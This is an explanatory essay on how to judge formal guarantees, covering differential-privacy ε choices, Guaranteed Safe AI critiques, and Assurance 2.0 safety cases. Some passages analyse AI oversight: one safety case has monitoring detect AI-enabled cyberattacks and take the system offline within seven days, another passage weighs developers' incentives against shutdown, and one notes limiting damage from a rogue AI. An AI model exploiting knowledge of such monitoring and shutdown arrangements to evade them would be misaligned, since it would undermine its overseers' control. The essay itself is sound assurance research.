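Some specialists would not accept ε alone as evidence in such cases. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked a panel of thirteen privacy experts how to assess synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates in place of real ones. The panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0, and that publishers should test differentially private data for leaks as they would any other synthetic data. Two of the thirteen were uncertain, mainly because they preferred "small" to "close to 0". That wording would have left the threshold unclear, since Pilgram and colleagues found researchers using 0.1 in one paper and accepting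 anything below 10 in another.

#### Replies in defence of a large epsilon

Ted works through an invented case very close to the officer's, a public model that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. Its developers cannot make it useful below ε = 42, but more careful accounting shows that the same program satisfies ε = 21. That figure covers all of a patient's visits together, while ε is 7 for a single visit and 2 for a single diagnosis. Three quarters of the patients have only one visit, so ε is 7 for them. The developers now know much more about whom the program protects and how well, without having changed it.

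Organisations that reject a large ε still have to decide whether to publish, and Ted argues that they rarely keep the data to themselves. They turn to methods such as k-anonymity, which provide no bound on privacy loss. Differential privacy is also easier to repair after a successful attack. Lowering ε far enough restores a meaningful bound, whereas raising k from 20 to 30 does not stop an attacker who compares overlapping releases. In the same post, John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the US Census Bureau, similarly argues that agencies should first move from infinite to bounded privacy loss and then work on lowering it.

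There is also evidence that large values of ε protect people better than the theorem alone guarantees. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, analysed two standard methods and found that a large ε often gives strong protection against practical attempts to discover whether someone's record was in the data. This is reassuring, but the proof was attractive because it held against every attacker, including future ones. If the hospital relies on protection from practical attackers only, it needs an argument about who those attackers are and what they know.

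Cyffers also warns that the criticism itself can do harm, because organisations that hear that nobody knows how to set ε may put off protecting their data or choose a method with no guarantee. Where every known algorithm needs a high ε, Cyffers suggests using differential privacy anyway, without claiming full privacy. Dwork and colleagues would find it hard to object to that, since their complaint is that the name "differential privacy" is still used when the protection is gone.

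### Proofs about a model of the world

In Guaranteed Safe AI, the part that needs explaining is a whole model of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, criticises the proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the methods used, but thinks its supporters promise too much. To rely on a proof that the warehouse robot will not hit anyone, a manager must believe that the world model matches the warehouse well enough. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this leaves the safety problem unsolved and that the developer has "just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather the developer spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen.

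Andrew Dickson's objection is about physical and social systems. Engineers proved that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed, but not that the craft would land or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson expects proofs about AI to have the same limit, covering only simplified and uncertain models of the world, and at best for short periods. People are even harder to model, so he does not expect a proof that a chatbot will never misinform anyone. Even with a good proof about a machine, a buyer would have to check whether the machine being sold is the one the proof describes.

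#### The published response

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, not an exact description. This means that it allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 without predicting its exact value. Similarly, the robot's engineers could assume that anyone may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and prove that the robot stops in time, without predicting where people will walk. The robot would then often stop for people who were never going to cross its path.

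This answers the claim that a useful model must be complete, but someone still has to provide evidence that nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 3 metres per second. People can at least check this in advance and monitor it while the robot works.

Hatfield-Dodds, replying in a comment, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This seems mistaken, because engineers have good reason to monitor whether a proof's assumptions hold. For example, if the proof assumes that nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 3 metres per second, a monitor can stop the robot when someone does.

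The argument is harder to settle for biology. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the simpler test of checking whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which is acceptable in an overapproximation. But even a perfect version would miss other dangers, since a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin can hurt people without infecting them.

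Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, suggests a narrower guarantee in another comment. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine will not make anything else. This theorem is much more plausible because it involves no biology. It also supports Hatfield-Dodds's point, since the board now has to make the hard judgement. Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because specialists can review a list more easily than a simulation of the human body.

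Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about scope holds up best. Supporters describe well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but appeal to the dangers of near-future AI when explaining why it matters. The response does limit itself to such domains, recommending the approach for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. It also agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can usefully verify the weights of a large model, and proposes checking the model's outputs instead. It argues that the approach matters because secure infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a criminal could do. That would be a real benefit, but it would not show that an AI system is safe. ARIA's decision to drop its second round of physical projects also fits the complaint.

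### A weak bound is still a bound

A guarantee can be worth something even if nobody has justified its parameter. An unexplained parameter can be strict. One organisation told Dwork and colleagues that its total ε of 0.1 was an arbitrary choice. Even a lax parameter sets a limit that an ordinary training program lacks. Suppose that some output of the hospital's training would appear once in a million runs without a certain patient's record. At ε = 8, and leaving δ aside, it can appear in at most about three runs in a thousand with the record.

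If the bound is true, most of the harm must come from what people do because of it. Suppose the hospital was going to publish the model anyway, with only the names deleted from the training data. Training it with differential privacy then makes the patients safer, however the company arrived at 8. But if the hospital would otherwise have kept the model private, publishing it because of the proof exposes patients to a new risk. Patients could also be harmed if the hospital had planned to let only its own doctors query the model, but dropped that restriction after seeing the proof.

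Much of the disagreement arises because people have different situations in mind. Ted assumes that the data will be released regardless, so any bound is an improvement. Cullen and colleagues are thinking of a company that had other defences, or would have built them, but relied on the certificate instead.

Some drawbacks of a guarantee remain even when its parameter is well explained and correctly understood. An attacker can exploit a published certificate, and the noise in private training usually makes a model less accurate. A hospital could get worse predictions and a bound that barely protects its patients. These drawbacks are reasons to ask whether a particular guarantee is worth having.

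### How people read guarantees

Research on whether unexplained parameters mislead people has mostly studied the public. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, tested this directly in an online survey of Americans. Respondents were told that the researchers wanted to know which of 200 websites each person had visited in the past year, and that a program would change some of the answers at random before sending them.

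The protection had three levels, set by the probability that the program would change each answer. At the weakest level, 1%, it would change about two answers in 200, and the total ε is 920. At 25%, each answer has an ε of ln 3, as in the two-coin survey, so the total for 200 answers is about 220. At 49%, Smart and colleagues put the total at 9.

The 308 people in the main experiment each read one of three descriptions. One came from Uber and did not mention a parameter. Another, adapted from Apple's, gave the value of ε with little to help readers interpret it. The third stated how many answers the program would change. The researchers then asked for the browsing data but did not collect any. If privacy theatre works, people with weak protection should have shared more readily when the description hid the weakness.

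The descriptions made little difference. Fewer than a quarter of the participants changed their minds after reading about the protection, and most had decided before they got to it. Many said their reason was that they trusted or distrusted the researchers, or had nothing to hide. This is evidence against the idea that a privacy label easily persuades people to share data. An earlier study did find that the Uber and Apple descriptions persuaded people, but its participants only said whether they would share data in a hypothetical case.

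Participants felt that they had understood the descriptions but did poorly on questions about them, and many thought the method protected them only from hackers. *I need a better description* (2021) likewise found that the descriptions in use set people's expectations haphazardly and often inaccurately. Researchers have tried translating ε into odds to make it clearer, and *What Are the Chances?* (2023) tested such explanations in a survey of 963 people. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research showing that numbers can improve comprehension, but that people who are less comfortable with numbers often still struggle.

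In the hospital's case, though, patients do not make the decision. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) observes that the people in the data typically have the least control over such a system. The more important readers are professionals, about whom there is less evidence. *I inherently just trust that it works* (2024) drew on interviews with five developers of differential privacy software and studies with 17 data analysts. It found that easier-to-use software did not always lead to better understanding, and that the software often did not guide analysts well towards correct use.

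Experts misread guarantees too, sometimes as weaker than they are. Dibia and colleagues describe a data release whose privacy unit was stated confusingly. Other researchers concluded that the guarantee was weaker than the publishers had claimed, and the publishers had to clarify it. Dibia and colleagues also interviewed 12 experts about what a standard privacy label should contain. The experts agreed on ε, δ and the privacy unit, but had only limited agreement on the normal range for some parameters. The hospital's officer could therefore learn from a complete label what the company had promised, but would have no agreed scale for judging it.

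Dibia and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how to explain these guarantees to legal and regulatory staff. None of these studies tested whether an organisation that has a proof gives up its other safeguards, which is what Cullen and colleagues fear most.

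## The view that a guarantee supports one step of a larger argument

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants usually treat a proof as evidence that, if certain assumptions hold, the system has a certain property. They must then argue in the safety case that the assumptions hold and that the property is the one people need. On this view, the hospital's privacy proof is useful but supports only one step of the argument for publishing the model.

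Cliff Jones, a computer scientist who helped to develop formal methods for software, wrote that whether a specification does anything useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quote him with approval in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* and add that developers cannot justify a critical system just by saying that someone has proved it correct or tested it.

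### Why aircraft need both proofs and tests

A catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of that type, which means roughly one failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, without other information, n hours of testing without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another n hours without one, so tests alone would have to last about 115,000 years.

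Engineers therefore start with reasons to believe that the software has no critical faults. If they are 95% confident of this and the software runs for n hours without failing, it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing. Regulators can also approve a few aircraft for a few months and use that experience to justify more flights, so they don't need assurance for the aircraft's whole life at the start. In that case, 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

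A proof can supply part of the initial confidence. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby note that confidence that a system has no faults is usually called the "probability of perfection". Even a correct proof leaves this probability below 100%, because engineers may have proved the wrong property, stated it badly or trusted a faulty tool. The idea suits the warehouse robot better than the hospital, because a braking network without faults always brakes when it should, while a privacy program without faults can still leak as much as ε = 8 allows.

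### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases. They designed it mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, but other researchers have applied it to AI. A case is a tree with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. Every step between them needs a written justification, and the lower claims must together entail the claim above. If they only make it likely, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the step is either fallacious or missing a claim. Developers use a "side-claim" to state the conditions under which a step is valid, so that reviewers can challenge them.

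The method separates what the evidence measures from what that measurement means for the safety case. For the hospital, the measured claim is that the training satisfied differential privacy with ε = 8 for each patient. The useful claim is that an insurer could learn almost nothing about a patient's diagnosis from the model. To infer the second claim from the first, the company needs side-claims, including that an ε of 8 is small enough and that the hospital will release nothing else from the same records.

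Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of skipping this step with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where there were no holes, because aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back. The count was accurate and had seemed a reason to armour the fuselage, but it measured damage among the survivors, and the air force wanted to know what made aircraft crash. An ε can also accurately measure something slightly different from what the officer needs to know.

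Evidence should also help distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares how likely the evidence would be in each case. By this standard, the hospital's proof is rather weak evidence that diagnoses are safe, because harmless and harmful programs can both have an ε of 8. An audit, in which skilled attackers try to extract diagnoses and the hospital measures their success, would distinguish them better.

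#### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason a claim might be false or its support might fail. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish defeaters by what they challenge. Someone might recover a diagnosis from the hospital's model, which would contradict the claim. A bug in the training code would undermine the evidence. If the company had protected each visit separately, the evidence could be sound but would not support a claim about patients.

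In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the top of the tree. Developers can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. They also have to keep track of how many doubts they accept, since ten minor ones might be tolerable but a hundred might not. If the defeater "nobody has explained why ε is 8" were left unresolved, the hospital's top claim would be unsupported, however good the mathematics.

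The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders look for defeaters too. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One of the reviewers said they found it partly because they had not set out to confirm that the system was safe.

#### Soundness and degree of belief

Bloomfield and Rushby assess whether an argument is sound before they ask how confident to be in it. An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. Since nobody can be certain of the premises, assessors must be confident that no credible new information would change their decision. Two sound cases can warrant different degrees of confidence because one may rest on more thorough tests.

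Bloomfield and Rushby check that an argument is sound before calculating confidence in it, because a calculation can hide a fatal gap. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. In one kind of example, an argument with nineteen strong supporting claims and one very weak one still gets a high overall score. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that their method would reject this argument as unsound before anyone calculated a score.

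### Evidence about a model and the safety of a system

Many of the conditions in a safety case concern the equipment and people around a model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that brings these together. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The structure links an ethical argument, an argument about the wider system, and arguments about the models in it, whether trained for one purpose or for general use. The hospital's privacy proof would belong to the argument about a model with one purpose. The officer's decision also depends on the ethical and system arguments.

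A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and human autonomy. An integrated case connects technical goals to what happens in practice. For example, Habli and colleagues discuss an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. It might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers can penalise the model for this during training, but only if clinicians have told them about the danger. A grounded case ties technical measurements to known hazards. A certified radius for an airport baggage scanner would therefore need a link to a hazard such as a missed knife.

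Feakins, Habli and colleagues make a related criticism of safety cases for the most advanced AI models. Developers tend to test a finished model for dangerous capabilities and argue from the results that they can release it. Safety engineers would start earlier, by identifying how the system could cause harm. They would eliminate each hazard if possible, reduce the risk if not, and have a named person or organisation accept responsibility for any remaining risk. Following this approach, the hospital would first consider whether it has to publish the model, or whether the company could leave the most sensitive records out of the training data. Differential privacy would come only after that, to reduce the risk that remains.

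Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods can handle large general-purpose networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for modest software. Some supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI prefer to check such a network's outputs rather than verify the network itself. Developers of the largest models may therefore have no proof to include in a safety case.

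Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, and that there is no robust evidence they work as a way of regulating. An inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 warned of "paper safety".

### How quickly confidence falls

Small doubts about the steps of an argument add up, even when every step looks strong. Barrett and colleagues show this with a published safety case template, which claims that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues criticised this claim for lacking an argument. Barrett and colleagues sketched one and examined a small part of it, the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline.

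This claim depends on three others. Monitoring must detect every new type of attack within one day, the developer must update the safety case within the next five, and the system must be offline within one more. Each has a piece of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, such as that a successful shutdown drill was realistic. Another side-claim says that no time is lost between the stages, which brings the number of components to seven. To show how the calculation works, Barrett and colleagues assigned these probabilities:

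| Stage | Claim, given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update the safety case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the system offline | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the three products gives about 0.22, and Barrett and colleagues put the overall confidence at about 0.2. They then calculated how probable each component would have to be for the overall confidence to reach 95%. If all seven have the same probability p, then p⁷ must equal 0.95, so p is about 99.3%. If each component had a probability of 95%, the overall confidence would be only about 70%.

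A real safety case would be much larger. With seventy components instead of seven, 99.3% for each would give about 61% overall, and reaching 95% would require about 99.93% for each. Barrett and colleagues think even 99.3% would be extremely difficult to achieve for claims about how people and organisations will behave.

#### Independence and the sum of doubts

Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that the claims are independent, so that learning that one is true would not affect confidence in the others. Here they probably are not independent because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the same staff and budget might support monitoring, updates and shutdown. If all the doubts had one shared cause, 95% confidence in each component would be enough.

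The "sum of doubts" method is more cautious. The doubt about a claim is one minus the confidence in it, and the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the separate claims. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, so overall confidence is at least 95.1%. With the probabilities in the table, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the method gives no lower bound above zero for overall confidence.

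This lower bound holds however the claims are related, and Bloomfield and Rushby list it as needing no assumption about dependence. Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it, too, assumes independence. The two methods give nearly the same result at high confidence (95.1% and 95.2%), so dependence could lower the 99.3% requirement but could hardly raise it.

Bloomfield and Rushby found that multiplying the probabilities of the three stages in this example is exactly right. Each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded, since the five days for the update begin only once someone has detected the attack. The multiplication therefore does not require the stages to be independent.

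The same arithmetic limits how much the hospital's proof can contribute. Suppose the officer is certain that the proof is correct, but only 90% confident in each of the four other claims that connect it to the patients' safety, such as the claim that 8 is small enough. If those claims are independent, overall confidence is about 66% (0.9⁴). More work on the mathematics could not increase it, but raising confidence in one of the other claims to 95% would bring it to about 69%.

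### What a second line of evidence adds

Confidence falls along a chain because every claim in it has to be true. Separate evidence for the same claim can raise confidence. Engineers call an argument with several such lines of evidence "multi-legged". Bloomfield and Rushby describe a developer who wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Tests make the developer 95% confident, and an automated analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. If the two fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

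Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, examined how much a second leg of argument helps when testing and formal verification support the same claim. In one plausible example, it reduced the doubt to a third. But they found that a second leg could sometimes leave people less confident than before, even when its results were entirely favourable. For example, tests with no failures and an easy proof might together make an engineer suspect that the specification is too weak.

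Shared assumptions are the main limit. A team may write a program and the standard for judging its test results from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, both can contain the same error, and the program can pass its tests despite being incorrect. In Bloomfield and Rushby's model, which uses invented probabilities, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. Requiring evidence that the specification is easy to test reduces this to 13%.

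For the hospital, an audit would be a good second source of evidence because it attacks the model the company actually trained and might reveal a coding error that the proof missed. But if the proof and the audit both treated each visit separately, both could miss the danger to a patient with twenty visits.

How to calculate confidence is less clear when the two legs may not be independent. In their example, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by a 90% confidence that the legs are diverse enough, and get 89.5%. This seems too low, because the tests alone had already justified 95%. Another of their formulas uses only the stronger leg and would keep the figure at 95%.

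Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to use the probability of perfection when a system has a backup. Suppose the warehouse robot's main controller fails to stop it in one emergency out of 1,000. A separate emergency stop is simple enough for engineers to verify and has a 1% chance of containing any fault. The probability that both fail in an emergency is then at most one in 100,000. An emergency stop without faults never fails, so the engineers don't have to show that the two devices fail independently from one emergency to the next. But if both devices rely on the same dirty sensor, a proof about the emergency stop's software does not justify the 1% figure.

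### Whether confidence figures are unexplained parameters too

Someone has to choose a figure such as 95% or 99.3%, and the choice can be as hard to justify as ε = 8. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how strong the evidence must be and does not explain how experts should arrive at their probabilities. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), and 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, while only one had a positive opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the varied evidence in an assurance case to a single number.

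Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates less arbitrary by asking a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of a small language model. For example, the panel gave a 67% probability that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. When the researchers repeated this ten times, the estimates for most defeaters varied by only a few percentage points. They had also tested the panel on 100 questions from a forecasting website, where its probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasts. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and success with general forecasting questions is limited evidence about claims like these.

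Confidence in a conclusion also depends on the formula used to combine confidence in its supporting claims. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, Bloomfield and Rushby get 55% with the sum of doubts, 61% with simple multiplication and 99.7% if the claims are independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion. Simple multiplication and the sum of doubts also give more thorough arguments lower scores, because deleting a claim and its evidence raises the score. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use, and tell assessors to choose a formula that fits how the claims support the conclusion.

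Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept the objection. They say that the absolute values mean little, and that people should use the estimates to compare arguments and find weak points. In the cyberattack example, Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting a doubt about detection would raise one probability from 0.6 to 0.85, while refuting a doubt about shutdown would raise another from 0.8 to 0.9. Overall confidence would rise by about 42% of its previous value in the first case and 12.5% in the second. The developer therefore has a reason to investigate detection first, even if the estimates are rough.

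A safety case that avoids numbers also depends on judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. As an example of the opposite problem, they cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on precise risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain part of such cases because some uncertainty is inevitable.

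This is a good defence of using confidence figures to improve a safety case, but not of approving a system because its score reaches 95%. If a decision needs a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating it in the claim and supporting it with evidence. For example, the hospital might claim that the chance of an insurer learning any patient's diagnosis from the model is below a stated limit. The company would then have to show how that limit follows from an ε of 8.

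## How organisations choose the privacy parameter

If the officer asks why ε is 8, the company may answer that other organisations have used similar values. The officer can check this fairly easily, because organisations have been publishing their values since the first known deployment of differential privacy in 2008. Their reasons for choosing those values are much harder to find.

### Values and reasons

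Khavkin and Toch, in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (2025), tried to collect this record systematically. They looked through company blogs and searched two academic databases for work that linked differential privacy to terms such as "privacy budget", "deploy" and "industry". They found 307 items, of which 140 remained after they removed duplicates and items that were off-topic or lacked detail. The 140 items are documents, not separate choices of ε. Seventeen give background on choosing parameters, 81 are academic papers that apply differential privacy, and 42 describe deployments by companies, governments and non-profits.

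The median ε was 0.1 in the academic papers, 2.7 in commercial deployments and 5.8 in governmental and non-profit ones. The hospital's ε of 8 is above all three medians but far below the survey's highest value, 35.62. The US Census Bureau used that value for statistics about businesses.

These medians don't show that governments protect people least. Khavkin and Toch converted ε to a daily figure, where they could, for organisations that process new data continually, but left it unchanged for one-off releases. A company that uses 2.7 a day reaches 18.9 in a week by simple addition, while a statistics office may use its 5.8 only once. The academic figure isn't quite comparable either, because researchers usually test several values on an existing dataset, and nobody has to rely on the results if a value such as ε = 0.1 makes them inaccurate.

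Khavkin and Toch also sorted the reasons that each source gave for its choice:

| Reason given | Academic papers (81) | Commercial deployments (32) | Governmental and non-profit deployments (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 8 | 2 |
| Arbitrary or unsupported | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Common practice | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Balance between privacy and usefulness | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Target fixed in advance | 5 | 5 | 4 |
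| Policy, law or ethics | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Organisations that deployed a system explained their choice of ε more often than academics did, but some of their explanations are uninformative. Google wrote that its statistics on vaccine searches protect users while being "as accurate and useful as possible", which would fit any ε. Targets fixed in advance are better reasons because someone can check them. One energy project chose ε to keep the error to 1%, and Google's mobility statistics had a target of about 3%. But an accuracy target only explains why ε is not smaller. None of the targets that Khavkin and Toch quote limits an attacker's chance of success, although a company could choose ε to do so.

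#### What the survey misses

Khavkin and Toch's survey can include only what organisations made public, and those with an embarrassing value have a reason not to publish it. Ted notes in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* that Google described the ε of a text-selection model for Android as "in the hundreds" without giving the figure. Khavkin and Toch had to leave that entry blank, so it could not raise the commercial median.

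A few organisations also dominate the sample. The Census Bureau made five of the ten governmental and non-profit deployments, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made three. Apple and Google made more than half of the commercial ones. The medians therefore mostly reflect the choices of a few privacy teams. Hospitals are nearly absent, and Khavkin and Toch report that health care has adopted differential privacy more slowly than other fields, partly because of legal obligations.

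The published reasons may not be the real ones. A team can write its justification after the decision, and a team that publishes no reason may still have debated ε for months. The people whose data was used seem to have had little influence on the choice. Khavkin and Toch found no deployment that let these people express their own privacy preferences.

### Why equal values of ε can differ

Even a complete record would be hard to use, because ε depends on the privacy unit and the period it covers. All four of these deployments have an ε of 2:

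| Deployment | What ε = 2 covers | Simple total over 28 days in one month |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's maps of movement during the pandemic | One user's data for a day | 56 |
| Google's statistics on travel in cities | One user's data for a week | 8 |
| Wikimedia's monthly statistics on editors | One editor's activity for a month, in one project and country | 2 for each project and country |
| Google Trends | One user's contribution to one search query | 2 for each different query |

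Better accounting would reduce the larger totals, but it would not make the four guarantees equivalent.

Converting two guarantees to the same period doesn't settle which is stronger, because the answer can depend on the period chosen. Ted compares a process with ε = 0.2 for each user's day with another that has ε = 3 for each user's month. The first protects a single day better, because the second only guarantees ε ≤ 3 for that day, but the second protects the whole month better, because 30 days at 0.2 add up to 6. The first process is therefore preferable for a patient who wants to hide one visit to a clinic, and the second for a patient who wants to hide a course of treatment that shows up in a month of records.

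The word "user" can also mean a device, an account or a household. Someone with a phone and a tablet may count as two users and get weaker protection than the published ε suggests. A patient whom a hospital has registered twice would have the same problem.

Guarantees also differ in whom they protect people from. Apple counts which kinds of health data people track on their phones, with an ε of 2 per user per day, the same as Facebook's maps. But Apple's devices add the noise before sending anything, so the bound holds even against Apple, whereas Facebook holds the real data. Google's search for new words to add to its phone keyboard has an ε of 10 for what each device sends and about 0.32 for the combined result. Khavkin and Toch found significantly higher values in the 12 deployments where users' devices add the noise than in the 38 where the organisation adds it. Noise from each device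 distorts the total more, and organisations compensate with a larger ε, so the higher values don't mean that the first group cares less about privacy.

Accounting can change ε too. Khavkin and Toch report ε = 0.998 for Wikipedia's recent page-view statistics, while Ted reports 0.72 for the same data and noise. Wikimedia did its accounting with another parameter, rho (ρ), and Ted converted it to ε with a larger δ and a tighter formula. Some published values are wrong. The energy company Recurve reported that sampling reduced the ε of one project from 6.8 to 0.843. Ted found that Recurve had used the wrong formula and that the correct one gives 4.72. But Recurve's sampling method may not meet the correct formula's assumptions, in which case ε is still 6.8.

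### Four choices

#### Microsoft's cap

Microsoft's policy for private machine learning allows a total ε of 4 for each user's data over six months. One product that follows the policy suggests replies to emails and chat messages. Microsoft's researchers had tested its method at ε values from 0.5 to 4, with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ as the representative setting. In the product, Microsoft used ε = 4, the policy's maximum, and δ = 10⁻⁷. The factor by which one user's data can change a probability is 55 in the product, up from 20 in the representative setting, and δ is a thousand times larger. Khavkin and Toch understate this change when they describe the guarantee as 33% weaker.

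Microsoft's company-wide cap stops each team from negotiating its own ε and obliges the company to consider each user's total. But the reply team set ε at the cap, which is 4 for each six-month period. The team can cite the policy as its reason for choosing 4, which leaves the policy's own choice of 4 to be justified. A person who uses the software for two years contributes four periods of data, and simple addition gives a total ε of 16.

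#### Google Trends

Google uses differential privacy to choose which searches to show as trending. In experiments with simulated users, Google's researchers protected each user's activity with ε = 6. For the live service they chose ε = 2 per query, counted each user at most once for each query and, before adding noise, excluded queries made by fewer than 50 users. Khavkin and Toch attribute the stricter setting to the sensitivity of real searches, such as those about medical conditions, and to the constant stream of new data.

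The protection for a single query became stronger, but the unit of protection also changed from a user to one user's contribution to one query. Someone who searches for three different symptoms has a total privacy parameter of 6, as in the experiment, and a fourth search brings it to 8. A person who searches for a long illness in many different ways may therefore have a weaker guarantee than the experiment provided.

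#### LinkedIn's audience statistics

LinkedIn lets marketers request statistics about the members who engage with their content. Each answer has an ε of 0.15, so one member's data can change the probability of an answer by at most about 16%, leaving δ aside. LinkedIn also limits how many queries each analyst can make, which gives a monthly total of ε = 34.9. LinkedIn could accurately report either value, but the monthly one allows a member's data to change the probability of a month's answers by a factor of more than a quadrillion.

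The monthly total applies to each analyst separately, so two analysts who pool their answers can learn more. Ted describes LinkedIn's other protections. New data arrives only once a day, and the same query on the same day always gets the same noisy answer, so an analyst can't remove the noise by repeating the query and averaging the answers. A safety case for this system would have to rely on such measures and on attempts to break them, because a bound of 34.9 rules out almost nothing.

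#### The 2020 US census

People must answer a census, so they can't protect themselves by declining. For the 2020 census data used to redraw electoral districts, the US Census Bureau set ε at 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for both.

John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, and Michael Hawes describe the census parameters as "primarily policy-driven" in an account quoted by Khavkin and Toch. The Bureau tried to balance its obligations to produce high-quality statistics and to keep each person's answers confidential. In Khavkin and Toch's reading, the Bureau had put privacy first in its earlier statistics on graduates' earnings, where the total ε was 3, and gave more weight to usefulness in the census.

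These grounds are legitimate, and somebody has to weigh the two obligations. The grounds explain why the Bureau could not pick a tiny ε or publish the exact answers, but they would fit an ε of 10 or 25 about as well as 17.14.

The Bureau has since chosen larger values. Its more detailed population and housing file, published in 2023, has an ε of 26.34 for people and 34.33 for housing. Ted lists two more files from the same census with ρ values of 19.8 and 17.8, about seven times the 2.63 for the redistricting data. These releases cover the same respondents, so the figure of 17.14 alone understates the total privacy loss.

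### What practitioners say about choosing

Khavkin and Toch cite an interview study by Sarathy and colleagues, who found that organisations often choose parameters by trial and error. The arbitrary ε of 0.1 comes from interviews that Dwork and colleagues held with 11 people from seven organisations about deployments in 2016.

Trial and error is a sensible way to find the smallest ε at which a product still works, but it can't show whether that ε is safe unless the trials include attacks. The trials can also leak information. If a team trains twenty versions on real records and publishes the best one, it has used the records twenty times, and the ε of the final version may not account for the other nineteen runs.

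Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 experts from ten organisations. The values of ε that these experts considered normal ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five said that values of 4 or below were common or ideal, two found values up to 10 reasonable, and one would accept 20 for data with many variables. One expert said that the values used in practice end up so large that the guarantees are not comforting. Some of these experts would accept the hospital's ε of 8, but others would find it worryingly high.

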